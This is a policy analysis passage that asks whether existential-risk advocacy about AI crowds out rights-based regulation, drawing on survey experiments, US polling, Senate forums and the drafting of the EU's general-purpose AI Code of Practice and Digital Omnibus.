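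On the third effect, Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. They cite Google, which took Gemini's image generator offline in February 2024 and called its biased pictures "unacceptable". But a company can apologise for a faulty product and still prefer to talk to legislators about superintelligence. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* notes that Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement at about the same time as he suggested that new EU rules on privacy, copyright and police use of AI might force OpenAI out of Europe. The timing doesn't prove what his motives were, but together with the executives' calls for a slowdown in 2026, it makes this effect hard to deny. Swoboda and colleagues argue more convincingly that the strategy would be risky for a company because frightened voters may also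 demand regulation of present harms.

On the fourth effect, they cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. They add that President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples refute the claim that politicians care only about the future, but not the claim that existential risk crowds out rights, because a state can pass a deepfake law and still drop a stronger law on automated decisions. A year after the veto, Newsom also signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, so California is no longer an example of a governor rejecting such legislation.

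The second premise assumes that one cause can gain attention only if another loses it. Swoboda and colleagues deny that this is generally true, citing figures Grunewald collected in 2023 that show Google searches related to AI ethics and funding for ethics organisations had held steady or grown. They concede that some distraction could occur in practice. For example, someone worried about bias might prioritise cleaning training data, which some views of existential risk imply would be useless. Grunewald's figures are good evidence that public interest is not fixed, but they have little bearing on how a committee divides its time or which clauses negotiators trade away.

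The reconstruction also requires more than the critics need to show. They would be right if talk of existential risk had only the fourth effect and legislators had shelved a discrimination bill as a result. Each resource that the two causes might share therefore needs a separate test.

### Four channels

| Channel | What is scarce | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | News space and people's capacity for worry | People care less about present harms after reading extinction warnings, or coverage of those harms falls as extinction coverage rises |
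| Legislative time | Hearings, debating time, and the working hours of legislators and their staff | A rights bill loses its hearing or vote to a bill on frontier models |
| Money and staff | Particular donors' budgets and specialists' careers | A donor ends rights grants to pay for existential-risk work, or specialists switch from one to the other |
| Wording of laws | The obligations that a majority will accept in one text | Negotiators drop or narrow a rights clause to keep a clause on catastrophic risk |

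Experiments can measure the first half of the attention channel by showing people different headlines and asking what worries them. News coverage is harder to interpret. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) argues that the press's obsession with doomsday obscures the collapse of America's public-interest regulators. An editor who runs a story about extinction may well leave out one about a regulator. But a regulator that no longer functions would fail to protect people whatever the press covered, so the collapse Bode describes is also a rival explanation for weak protection.

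Dates can help separate such explanations. Prospect reported that more than 20 US cities and states had banned or restricted police use of face recognition. If such bans became rarer after the extinction statements of 2023, that would fit the critics' account. But New Orleans had already loosened its ban in 2022, when violent crime was rising, so a researcher would first have to rule out fear of crime as the cause.

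Legislative time is the easiest resource to count. In late 2023, Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine "AI Insight Forums" for senators. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) covered them as they happened. The eighth was about "risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios". *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Schumer's office, lists speakers including Yoshua Bengio, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders later financed Leading the Future.

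Haven (2023), in *Written Statement*, argued at the same forum that the best way to address AI's theoretical future risks is to address the harms Americans suffer now. Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, asked for enforceable rules on civil rights and data protection. One session in nine is a modest share, and other sessions dealt with privacy, elections and work. But the count leaves out senators' staff work between sessions, where a Horizon fellow might make a difference.

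AI safety and civil rights compete for money only if the same donor might have funded either. Moskovitz's gifts to AI safety took nothing from civil-rights groups if he would otherwise have spent the money on malaria nets. The Ford Foundation is a better place to look for competition because it funds civil rights and has a limited budget for technology. Ford Foundation's *Institute for Advanced Study* records $200,000 in 2023 for a working group on both near- and long-term harms. The long-term work took money from rights work if Ford would otherwise have spent the whole sum on near-term harms, but it may have taken none if the group's members would never have met without an interest in both.

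People are harder to replace than money. Mulgan (2026) claims in *The AI distraction machine* that technology companies set up ethics centres and focus on model safety to avoid legislation, and that the centres absorb bright people who might otherwise work on enforceable rules. This criticism applies to academic AI ethics as much as to existential-risk research. Career histories could test it by showing whether people in safety jobs had previously worked on discrimination or privacy. Someone who came from theoretical physics probably would not have worked on enforceable rules anyway.

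Of the ways existential risk might crowd out rights, changing the wording of laws is closest to what critics mean, but people often mistake an addition to a law for a replacement. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* notes that even the EU's AI Act devotes a section to systemic risks. The section shows that concern about these risks reached the text, but showing that it displaced anything would require comparing successive drafts and finding a right that shrank as the section grew. Definitions matter too, since a law that applies only above a threshold of computing power will not cover a small program that screens tenants. However, that program was no more regulated before the law existed.

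### Why the opposite could happen

Extinction warnings might also help rights-based regulation. Someone who comes to distrust AI companies over one danger may trust them less on others, and a legislator who favored industry self-regulation may change their mind. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that existential risk can draw attention to other risks because so many of them could lead to it. Amy Kremer of Humans First moved in the opposite direction, from concern about present harms to support for government approval of new models.

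A falling share is therefore poor evidence of a loss. Suppose a committee spends 20 hours a year on AI, all of them on rights. After an extinction scare it spends 50 hours on AI, 30 of them on rights. The share spent on rights has fallen from 100% to 60%, but the time has risen by ten hours. If the total had stayed at 20 hours, the same 60% share would have meant 12 hours on rights, a loss of eight. Critics tend to assume that the total is fixed, while their opponents tend to assume that it grows. Both can be right about different channels in the same year. For instance, public concern about every kind of AI harm might rise while a negotiator gives up a right to compensation to save an audit requirement.

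If concerns about extinction and rights compete, rights bills should do worse where extinction warnings have had the most influence, other things being equal. If the concerns reinforce each other, those bills should do better there, or at least gain supporters who first became interested in AI because of the warnings. But other things are seldom equal, because a legislature that worries about extinction may just be more willing to regulate technology in general.

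### A test for particular laws

A claim that existential-risk advocacy crowded out a right in a given law should meet four conditions.

1. The rights provision lost ground. It disappeared, became narrower, came later or lost its enforcement, compared with an earlier draft or an existing law.
2. Existential-risk advocates or their framing played a part in the decision. As with the Horizon fellows, access alone is not enough.
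3. A shared resource links the loss to the advocacy, such as one remaining day of debate or a trade between two clauses.
4. Industry lobbying, party politics or economic competition do not explain the loss by themselves.

The fourth condition follows from the definition of crowding out. If lobbyists would have defeated the provision anyway, existential-risk advocacy did not weaken the law. The condition includes the words "by themselves" because a provision can survive lobbying alone but fail when its supporters have also turned to other issues. In that case, the advocacy is a partial cause of the failure.

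The test is strict and will miss some real losses, because comparing drafts can't detect a bill that was never written. AI Now means this kind of loss when it speaks of a narrower debate. Finding such losses would require comparing many legislatures over several years.

In a hypothetical case, a state senate is debating a bill with two parts. The first would let tenants rejected by a landlord's screening software demand an explanation and sue. The second would make developers of frontier models pay for independent audits. In the last week of the session, the sponsor deletes the right to sue, and the rest of the bill passes.

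The drafts show that tenants lost the ability to sue, unless the state's housing law already let them sue on the same grounds. Emails show that an adviser from an existential-risk group told the sponsor that a fight over lawsuits could keep the audit provisions from passing. The senate had one day of debate left, enough for one disputed subject, so the lawsuit and audit provisions were competing for time. The bill meets the first three conditions.

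The other possible cause is the landlords' association, which had lobbied against the right to sue for months. A provision needs 21 votes in the 40-member senate, and a count taken after the landlords' campaign found 23 senators in favour of the right to sue, so the lobbying had not been enough to defeat it. Unless the sponsor had some other reason to delete it, the best explanation is that the audits crowded it out. If the count had found only 17 in favour, the provision would have failed even without the adviser's email, though the email would still embarrass the group that sent it.

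The case is less clear if the email came from the company that makes the screening software. Its lobbyist tells the sponsor that tenant lawsuits are trivial compared with the risk of extinction. The sponsor, who had 23 votes and had resisted the landlords all year, agrees to the deletion. The second condition is met because the advocates' framing played a part, even though no advocate asked for the deletion. The fourth depends on whether the sponsor would have refused an ordinary argument about costs from the same lobbyist.

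## Do extinction warnings reduce public concern about present harms?

Extinction warnings do not seem to make the public less concerned about the harm AI already does. In the best test so far, people who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more worried about that, but there was no consistent sign that they worried less about present harms such as bias or lost jobs. Polls fit this result, since Americans have grown more worried about AI's effect on jobs and schools while extinction warnings reached a mass audience. But this evidence covers only public attention, one of the four channels through which existential risk might crowd out rights-based regulation, and a committee can still neglect a bill that most voters would like.

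### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the critics' claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nobody took part twice.

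In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

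Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first study they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely it was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi thought this question conflated two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third study used all three ratings.

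The table gives the average effect of reading the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
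|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Present harm is likely within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harm would be significant (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines did raise people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe. In the first study, they also raised estimates of its capacity to cause harm now, whereas a distraction effect would have lowered them.

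The only result that supports the critics comes from the second study, in which people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the correction, the drop just missed significance (P = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce it, and the published P-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A drop as large as the one in the second study is therefore unlikely among Americans. But the third study included no Britons, who made up half of the second study's participants.

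Participants in the third study thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is strange if they took the question literally, since human extinction would be far worse than biased hiring software. Perhaps they were reporting a general sense of seriousness.

### What the experiments leave open

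Hoes and Gilardi write in their discussion, as in their article's title, that reading about existential risk does not reduce concern for immediate harms. Their results support only the weaker conclusion they also state, that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post by a writer who takes existential risk seriously, concludes without any such qualification that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

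Participants saw only five headlines on one occasion, so the experiment can't establish the effect of months of extinction coverage. Longer exposure might gradually push other harms out of people's minds, or people might stop noticing the warnings. The participants had also lived through 2023, when extinction warnings were all over the news. If that coverage had already made people care less about bias, it would have affected the control group too, and comparing the groups would not reveal the effect.

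Participants also did not have to choose between the two kinds of harm. They could rate both a nine, whereas an editor with one free slot has to leave a story out. A study closer to the editor's choice would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms, but the effects above compare readers with people who read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development and asked about support for AI policies, but their published test of distraction relies on the three ratings, which measure opinion rather than action.

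These experiments also did not study legislators or editors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, rightly treats the Zurich result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, a claim that a survey of newspaper readers cannot settle.

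Evidence on news coverage and parliaments would address the question more directly. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 analysis of British headlines by J. Roe and M. Perkins as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often has existential themes. But the fact that such stories are common does not show that they replaced stories about discrimination.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks the committee listed were cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. Discrimination was not among them, so a committee that sets aside extinction warnings may turn to security instead of rights.

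### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Search and funding records can cover months instead of minutes. Swoboda and colleagues rely on figures that Grunewald collected in late 2023, which compare the period before that spring's extinction warnings with the months after them. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk side than to the critics, but reported some evidence for both sides.

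Grunewald found that Google searches for critics and ethics organisations had mostly held steady or risen, and also estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches on 14 related topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. Ten of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in existential risk apparently raised interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and in the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of AI hype. It apparently lowered interest in copyright and, very slightly, in "AI ethics". These estimates assume that only general interest in AI drove both kinds of search, which is hard to believe. A big copyright lawsuit, for example, could change searches for copyright regardless of what people thought about extinction.

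Several critics also gained Twitter followers faster during the scare, but some of the new followers may have been interested in the argument about extinction rather than the research on bias.

In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Gebru's institute, DAIR, also got a larger annual sum than before. However, foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have begun planning these grants before the extinction warnings.

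Three of the four roundtables on risk at the Bletchley summit dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald took this as only weak evidence that existential risk crowds out attention to present harms, because an international summit has reason to concentrate on global dangers.

The main problem with all these figures is that ChatGPT had just made people more interested in everything about AI. Even if attention to bias grew in 2023, it might have grown more without the extinction warnings.

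### Which messages move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) made 1,063 Americans choose between worries about AI. The October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. The survey aimed to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

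Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by those about children and then those about weapons of mass destruction, which scored modestly. Respondents more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk ranked last overall.

Three messages are a small sample for a whole theme. The mental-health average was low largely because of one message about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme would have scored zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A better message on extinction might have raised that theme's score too. The abstract's claim that existential risk came last in every demographic group is also exaggerated, because it came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

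The result is not very encouraging for defenders of rights-based regulation. None of the six themes was discrimination, privacy or surveillance. Inequality, the closest to them, did badly overall, although it was the strongest theme for people aged 25 to 34. Trippenbach and colleagues say that stories of AI bias can seem as remote from daily life as stories of extinction. A worker may fear losing her job to AI without ever having wondered whether a program ranked her CV unfairly.

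The researchers had an interest in the outcome. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and they want public pressure to produce rules against catastrophic risk. They say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They plan to start with harms that people already care about and use the resulting pressure to win safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, presents this as the way to successful regulation.

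The ranking supports that plan, and the same people wrote the messages, which is a reason for caution. But advocates had no obvious motive to find that their own central message failed. If other advocates follow the advice, they will talk more about present harms in public, though mostly about those that help them argue for the laws they want. Of the measures in the plan, liability could help a rejected job applicant, but testing models for dangerous abilities would not.

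Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches up to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but were rare even then. The Bletchley summit hardly affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Few people looked up extinction warnings for most of that period, so the warnings can hardly have distracted the public.

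### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Pollsters began asking about extinction more often in 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. Their results depend heavily on the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys that had recruited people at random. He left out polls of volunteers because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas a random-sample survey with the same question found 3%.

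The questions below come from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac's earlier poll in March, Pew Research Center (2026), and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* asked about technology in general, not only AI.

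| Subject | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Quinnipiac University, September: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Extinction | Jain, May–June: how likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Extinction | YouGov: concern that "a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 41% concerned |
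| Privacy | YouGov: concern about technology's effect on personal privacy | 83% concerned |
| Surveillance | YouGov: concern about its effect on government surveillance | 76% concerned |
| Jobs | Quinnipiac University, March: whether AI will increase or decrease "job opportunities for people", or make little difference | 70% decrease |
| Daily life | Pew Research Center, June: how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" | 52% more concerned than excited |

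The gap between 73% and 27% comes partly from the wording. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be "somewhat concerned" about it because it would be terrible. The two polls also used different samples, and Jain's came before the summer's events. Roser reads the 73% as the share who believe there is a risk, which is reasonable as long as it isn't confused with the share who expect a disaster.

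YouGov gives the best comparison of extinction with a rights issue because it asked the same people about both. Twice as many were concerned about privacy as about the end of the human race. None of the questions in the table mentions discrimination, but Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making, included inequality and discrimination in a study of 16 worries about AI. It found that conservatives worried slightly less about them than other people did.

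Fear of extinction has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov relies on volunteers, so the change is more informative than the exact level. If fear of extinction displaced concern about discrimination, the effect would now be most likely to appear among liberals. A pollster could test this by asking the same liberals about both concerns over several years.

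Other polling trends do not suggest that extinction warnings distract the public from present harms. The share of Americans telling Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In September, after Coxon's post, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

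*Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,273 adults conducted in October, about a month after Coxon's resignation. Expectations that AI would harm the environment and schools had risen sharply, and young adults accounted for much of the rise. This is strong evidence against the idea that people can worry about only one AI harm at a time, although it concerns schools and the environment, not civil rights.

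Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and then stayed at about that level. The extinction statements came out in 2023, but ChatGPT's arrival could explain the increase equally well.

People can also worry about something without giving it much attention. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, and only about 2% both thought extinction likely and named it. So at least until the summer of 2026, fear of extinction could have drawn little public attention away from other issues.

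## Did existential-risk concerns weaken rights protections in the European Union?

Existential-risk concerns probably helped weaken one rights protection in the European Union, but did little or nothing to cause a second, larger loss. In March 2025, the experts drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI took discrimination off the list of risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess, but kept loss of control on it. In 2026, the EU passed the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules on hiring software and other stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months. Companies and governments wanted that delay for economic reasons, and the technical standards were late.

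### The risk list in the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but leaves most of the method to a Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, and providers that sign can use it to show they comply with the Act. The Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the Code, and from September 2024 about 1,000 participants could comment on their drafts, according to Euronews (2025).

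The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights" or society as a whole. It must also be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The definition therefore includes harm to fundamental rights but also requires a link to high-impact capabilities, and the drafters and their critics came to disagree about how these two parts of the definition relate.

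The table shows which risks a provider always had to treat as systemic ("compulsory") in each version.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
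| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Harmful manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Possible further risk | Provider must consider it |
| Privacy infringements | Possible further risk | Provider must consider it | Possible further risk | Provider must consider it |

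The first draft also included a sixth compulsory risk, the use of models to automate AI research, which the drafters later merged into the loss-of-control risk.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, released in December, described discrimination more fully than the first draft had. It gave as examples the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and models that pass illegal discriminatory patterns on to many applications built on them. A CV-screening tool that runs on a frontier model could fit both examples.

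The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced the compulsory list to four risks. It moved discrimination to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration", alongside privacy and child sexual abuse material. A provider still had to address any of these risks that it could reasonably foresee and that was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Critics called the appendix voluntary, which slightly overstates the change given this duty, but the provider would be the first to judge whether a risk met these conditions.

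After the move, a provider had to define levels of danger in advance for each compulsory risk, including one it would treat as unacceptable. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, points out that providers had no such duty for discrimination. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the provider had selected, so if a provider decided that bias was not a systemic risk of its model, the assessors did not have to check that decision.

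### The drafters' reasons

The drafters wrote that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They called some of the omitted risks serious but thought other rules dealt with them better, namely the Act's own chapters on AI systems, the GDPR, and two EU laws on large online companies (the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act).

There is a reasonable case for this. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends partly on the employer's instructions and the CVs it receives, and the model's developer sees neither. Small, old programs can also discriminate, so discrimination doesn't seem to be a risk specific to frontier models. The developer is, however, much better placed than a bank's recruitment department to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

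CDT replied that the other laws leave gaps. Many products built on a systemic-risk model are not high-risk systems, so most of the Act's rules on systems don't apply to them. The maker of a high-risk system must reduce only the risks it can reasonably address through its own design or information, and it usually can't retrain someone else's model. The Digital Services Act's risk assessments cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The third draft also required model providers to document how they looked for biases in their training data, but they had to show the documentation only to the authorities. The drafters expected the company building the hiring tool to deal with the bias, but that company had no right to see the documentation.

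The drafters' legal argument was stronger, but not conclusive. In March 2025 eight people who had negotiated the Act, from four political groups in the European Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They said that making the assessment of rights risks voluntary was "never the intention" of their agreement. They argued that a model's capabilities help determine whether the rules cover it, but that the provider of any covered model must assess every kind of systemic risk, including risks to rights and democracy. They added that a code of practice cannot narrow a law that elected legislators have passed, and asked Virkkunen to reject any code that did.

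The drafters have a point about the wording. The definition applies the phrase about high-impact capabilities to the risk itself, and the negotiators' reading gives that phrase little effect. But the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that general-purpose models can pose. More importantly, the drafters used the same definition in December and kept discrimination on the list, so they evidently didn't think then that the law required them to remove it, though it may have allowed them to.

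Discrimination may also meet the drafters' own condition. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against it. One line of research on an American dialect is thin evidence about hiring in Europe, but it shows that a model can become more biased as it becomes more capable, which the drafters' reasoning makes easy to overlook.

### Who wanted what

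Rights groups had complained about the list before discrimination was removed from it. CDT Europe, the Center's Brussels branch, objected that the first draft favoured "catastrophic" and "existential" risks of unclear likelihood over well-documented harms. Discrimination came last on that list, an order CDT Europe called "backwards". It wanted the drafters to drop the words "large-scale", which could exclude discrimination against small minorities, and "illegal", which could exclude unfair treatment on grounds that EU law does not yet protect, such as social class. It also warned that providers with limited staff would spend their time on speculative dangers.

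Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, made a similar argument about resources in *EU AI Act*, its comment on the same draft. This is the most concrete version of the crowding-out charge, because testing a model for weapons knowledge takes a team's time away from testing it for bias. But both organisations were making a prediction, and neither could yet point to a provider that had cut its work on bias.

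After the third draft, rights organisations sent Virkkunen an open letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and the children's charity 5Rights. They objected to another of the drafters' justifications, that companies would find it easier to comply with a framework many of them already used. According to the letter, all but one of the company frameworks the drafters cited failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material, and those of Meta and Google left out bias and discrimination. The consumer federation BEUC also objected to the list. Its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) accepts that the Act limited the drafters but argues that they still had ample room to protect consumers better.

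Two of the letter's signatories, The Future Society and Pour Demain, are think tanks that also work on the dangers of advanced AI. Their support shows that the two camps were not simply opposed, since at least some people who worry about loss of control wanted the assessment of discrimination risks to stay compulsory.

Companies wanted the whole Code to be less strict. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had better access to the drafters than other participants and had used it to weaken the rules.

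Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, but other evidence supports their claims about access. In the third draft, the drafters' account of the process lists special workshops for model providers. According to BEUC, the organisers held a workshop with civil society on 24 March 2025, almost two weeks after the third draft came out. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) reported in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission again gave a few leading American companies privileged access in June, as the drafting was ending. Meta still refused to sign the final version.

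### What the final Code requires on rights

The drafters moved part of the way back. Under the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a provider must always assess the four compulsory risks. It must also look for others, in three steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression.
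2. It analyses the nature and possible sources of each risk. The sources to consider include "discriminatory bias" and, for the first time, capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic. To qualify, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

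If the provider decides that discrimination qualifies, it must test for it, estimate how likely and how severe it is, and hold back the model if the risk is unacceptable. The provider has more freedom here than with the four compulsory risks, since it can use other criteria if measurable danger levels don't suit the risk. If it decides that discrimination does not qualify, the Code requires nothing more. CSET's summary of the chapter also distinguishes the four risks that providers always assess from others that they are expected to identify.

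Some rights concerns also remain in the compulsory list, where harmful manipulation includes exploiting people because of protected characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. This would cover a model that targets a minority with deceptive messages, but not one that gives lower scores to job applications from members of that minority.

The Code did not change providers' legal duty under the Act to reduce systemic risks, and the AI Office could still decide that large-scale discrimination is one of those risks. The Office would then have to defend that interpretation against a company that had followed the Code in good faith.

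### Did existential risk displace discrimination?

The four-part test for crowding out requires that a right was lost, that existential-risk advocates or their framing played a role, that a shared resource was involved, and that no other cause was enough by itself to explain the loss. Protection against discrimination did weaken between December 2024 and July 2025, although the final text is stronger than the March draft.

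Several of the drafters had ties to existential-risk advocacy. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, chaired the working group on technical safeguards. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute. But the researcher Matthias Samwald led a different working group, which was responsible for risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament known for her work on digital rights, chaired the group on governance. The same thirteen people had produced the December draft, so their backgrounds can't explain why they changed their minds.

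The company frameworks are better evidence of influence. METR, the evaluator that grew out of Paul Christiano's research centre, helped develop the idea for them in 2023. Companies built them around weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. The drafters started from these frameworks and adopted their priorities, so advocates did not need to ask them to drop discrimination as a risk.

Both causes depended on how many obligations companies would accept. Because signing was voluntary, the drafters needed a text that the big developers would agree to, and civil-society groups feared in their letter that the drafters were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". If the drafters could keep only a short list of risks, each one they kept made it harder to keep another. Nobody has published a note or an email in which a drafter drops discrimination from the list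 to keep loss of control, so this part of the case is an inference.

Lobbying explains why the list got shorter better than it explains why discrimination was the risk removed. Not all companies liked the four risks that remained. Hugging Face complained that the third draft had enshrined two of the most problematic categories. But most large developers already had procedures for weapons and loss of control, so keeping those risks required little extra work from them. Most likely, industry pressure shortened the list, and the existential-risk framing, by then built into company practice, influenced which risks stayed. That would make the framing a partial cause of the removal. The main alternative is that the drafters came to read the definition more strictly. Their published explanation supports this, and a stricter reading would have removed discrimination without any bargaining over which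 risks to keep.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus affected far more of the AI Act's protection of rights. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The Commission wanted the start of the high-risk rules to depend on when technical standards were finished, with a final deadline. Parliament and the member states replaced this with fixed dates.

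| Duties | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

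The dates for general-purpose models come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Act's bans had applied since February 2025 and stayed in force.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause on the Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had also proposed a pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommended pausing the stage covering high-risk systems until its drawbacks were better understood. His 2024 report on Europe's weak growth had set much of the Commission's economic agenda.

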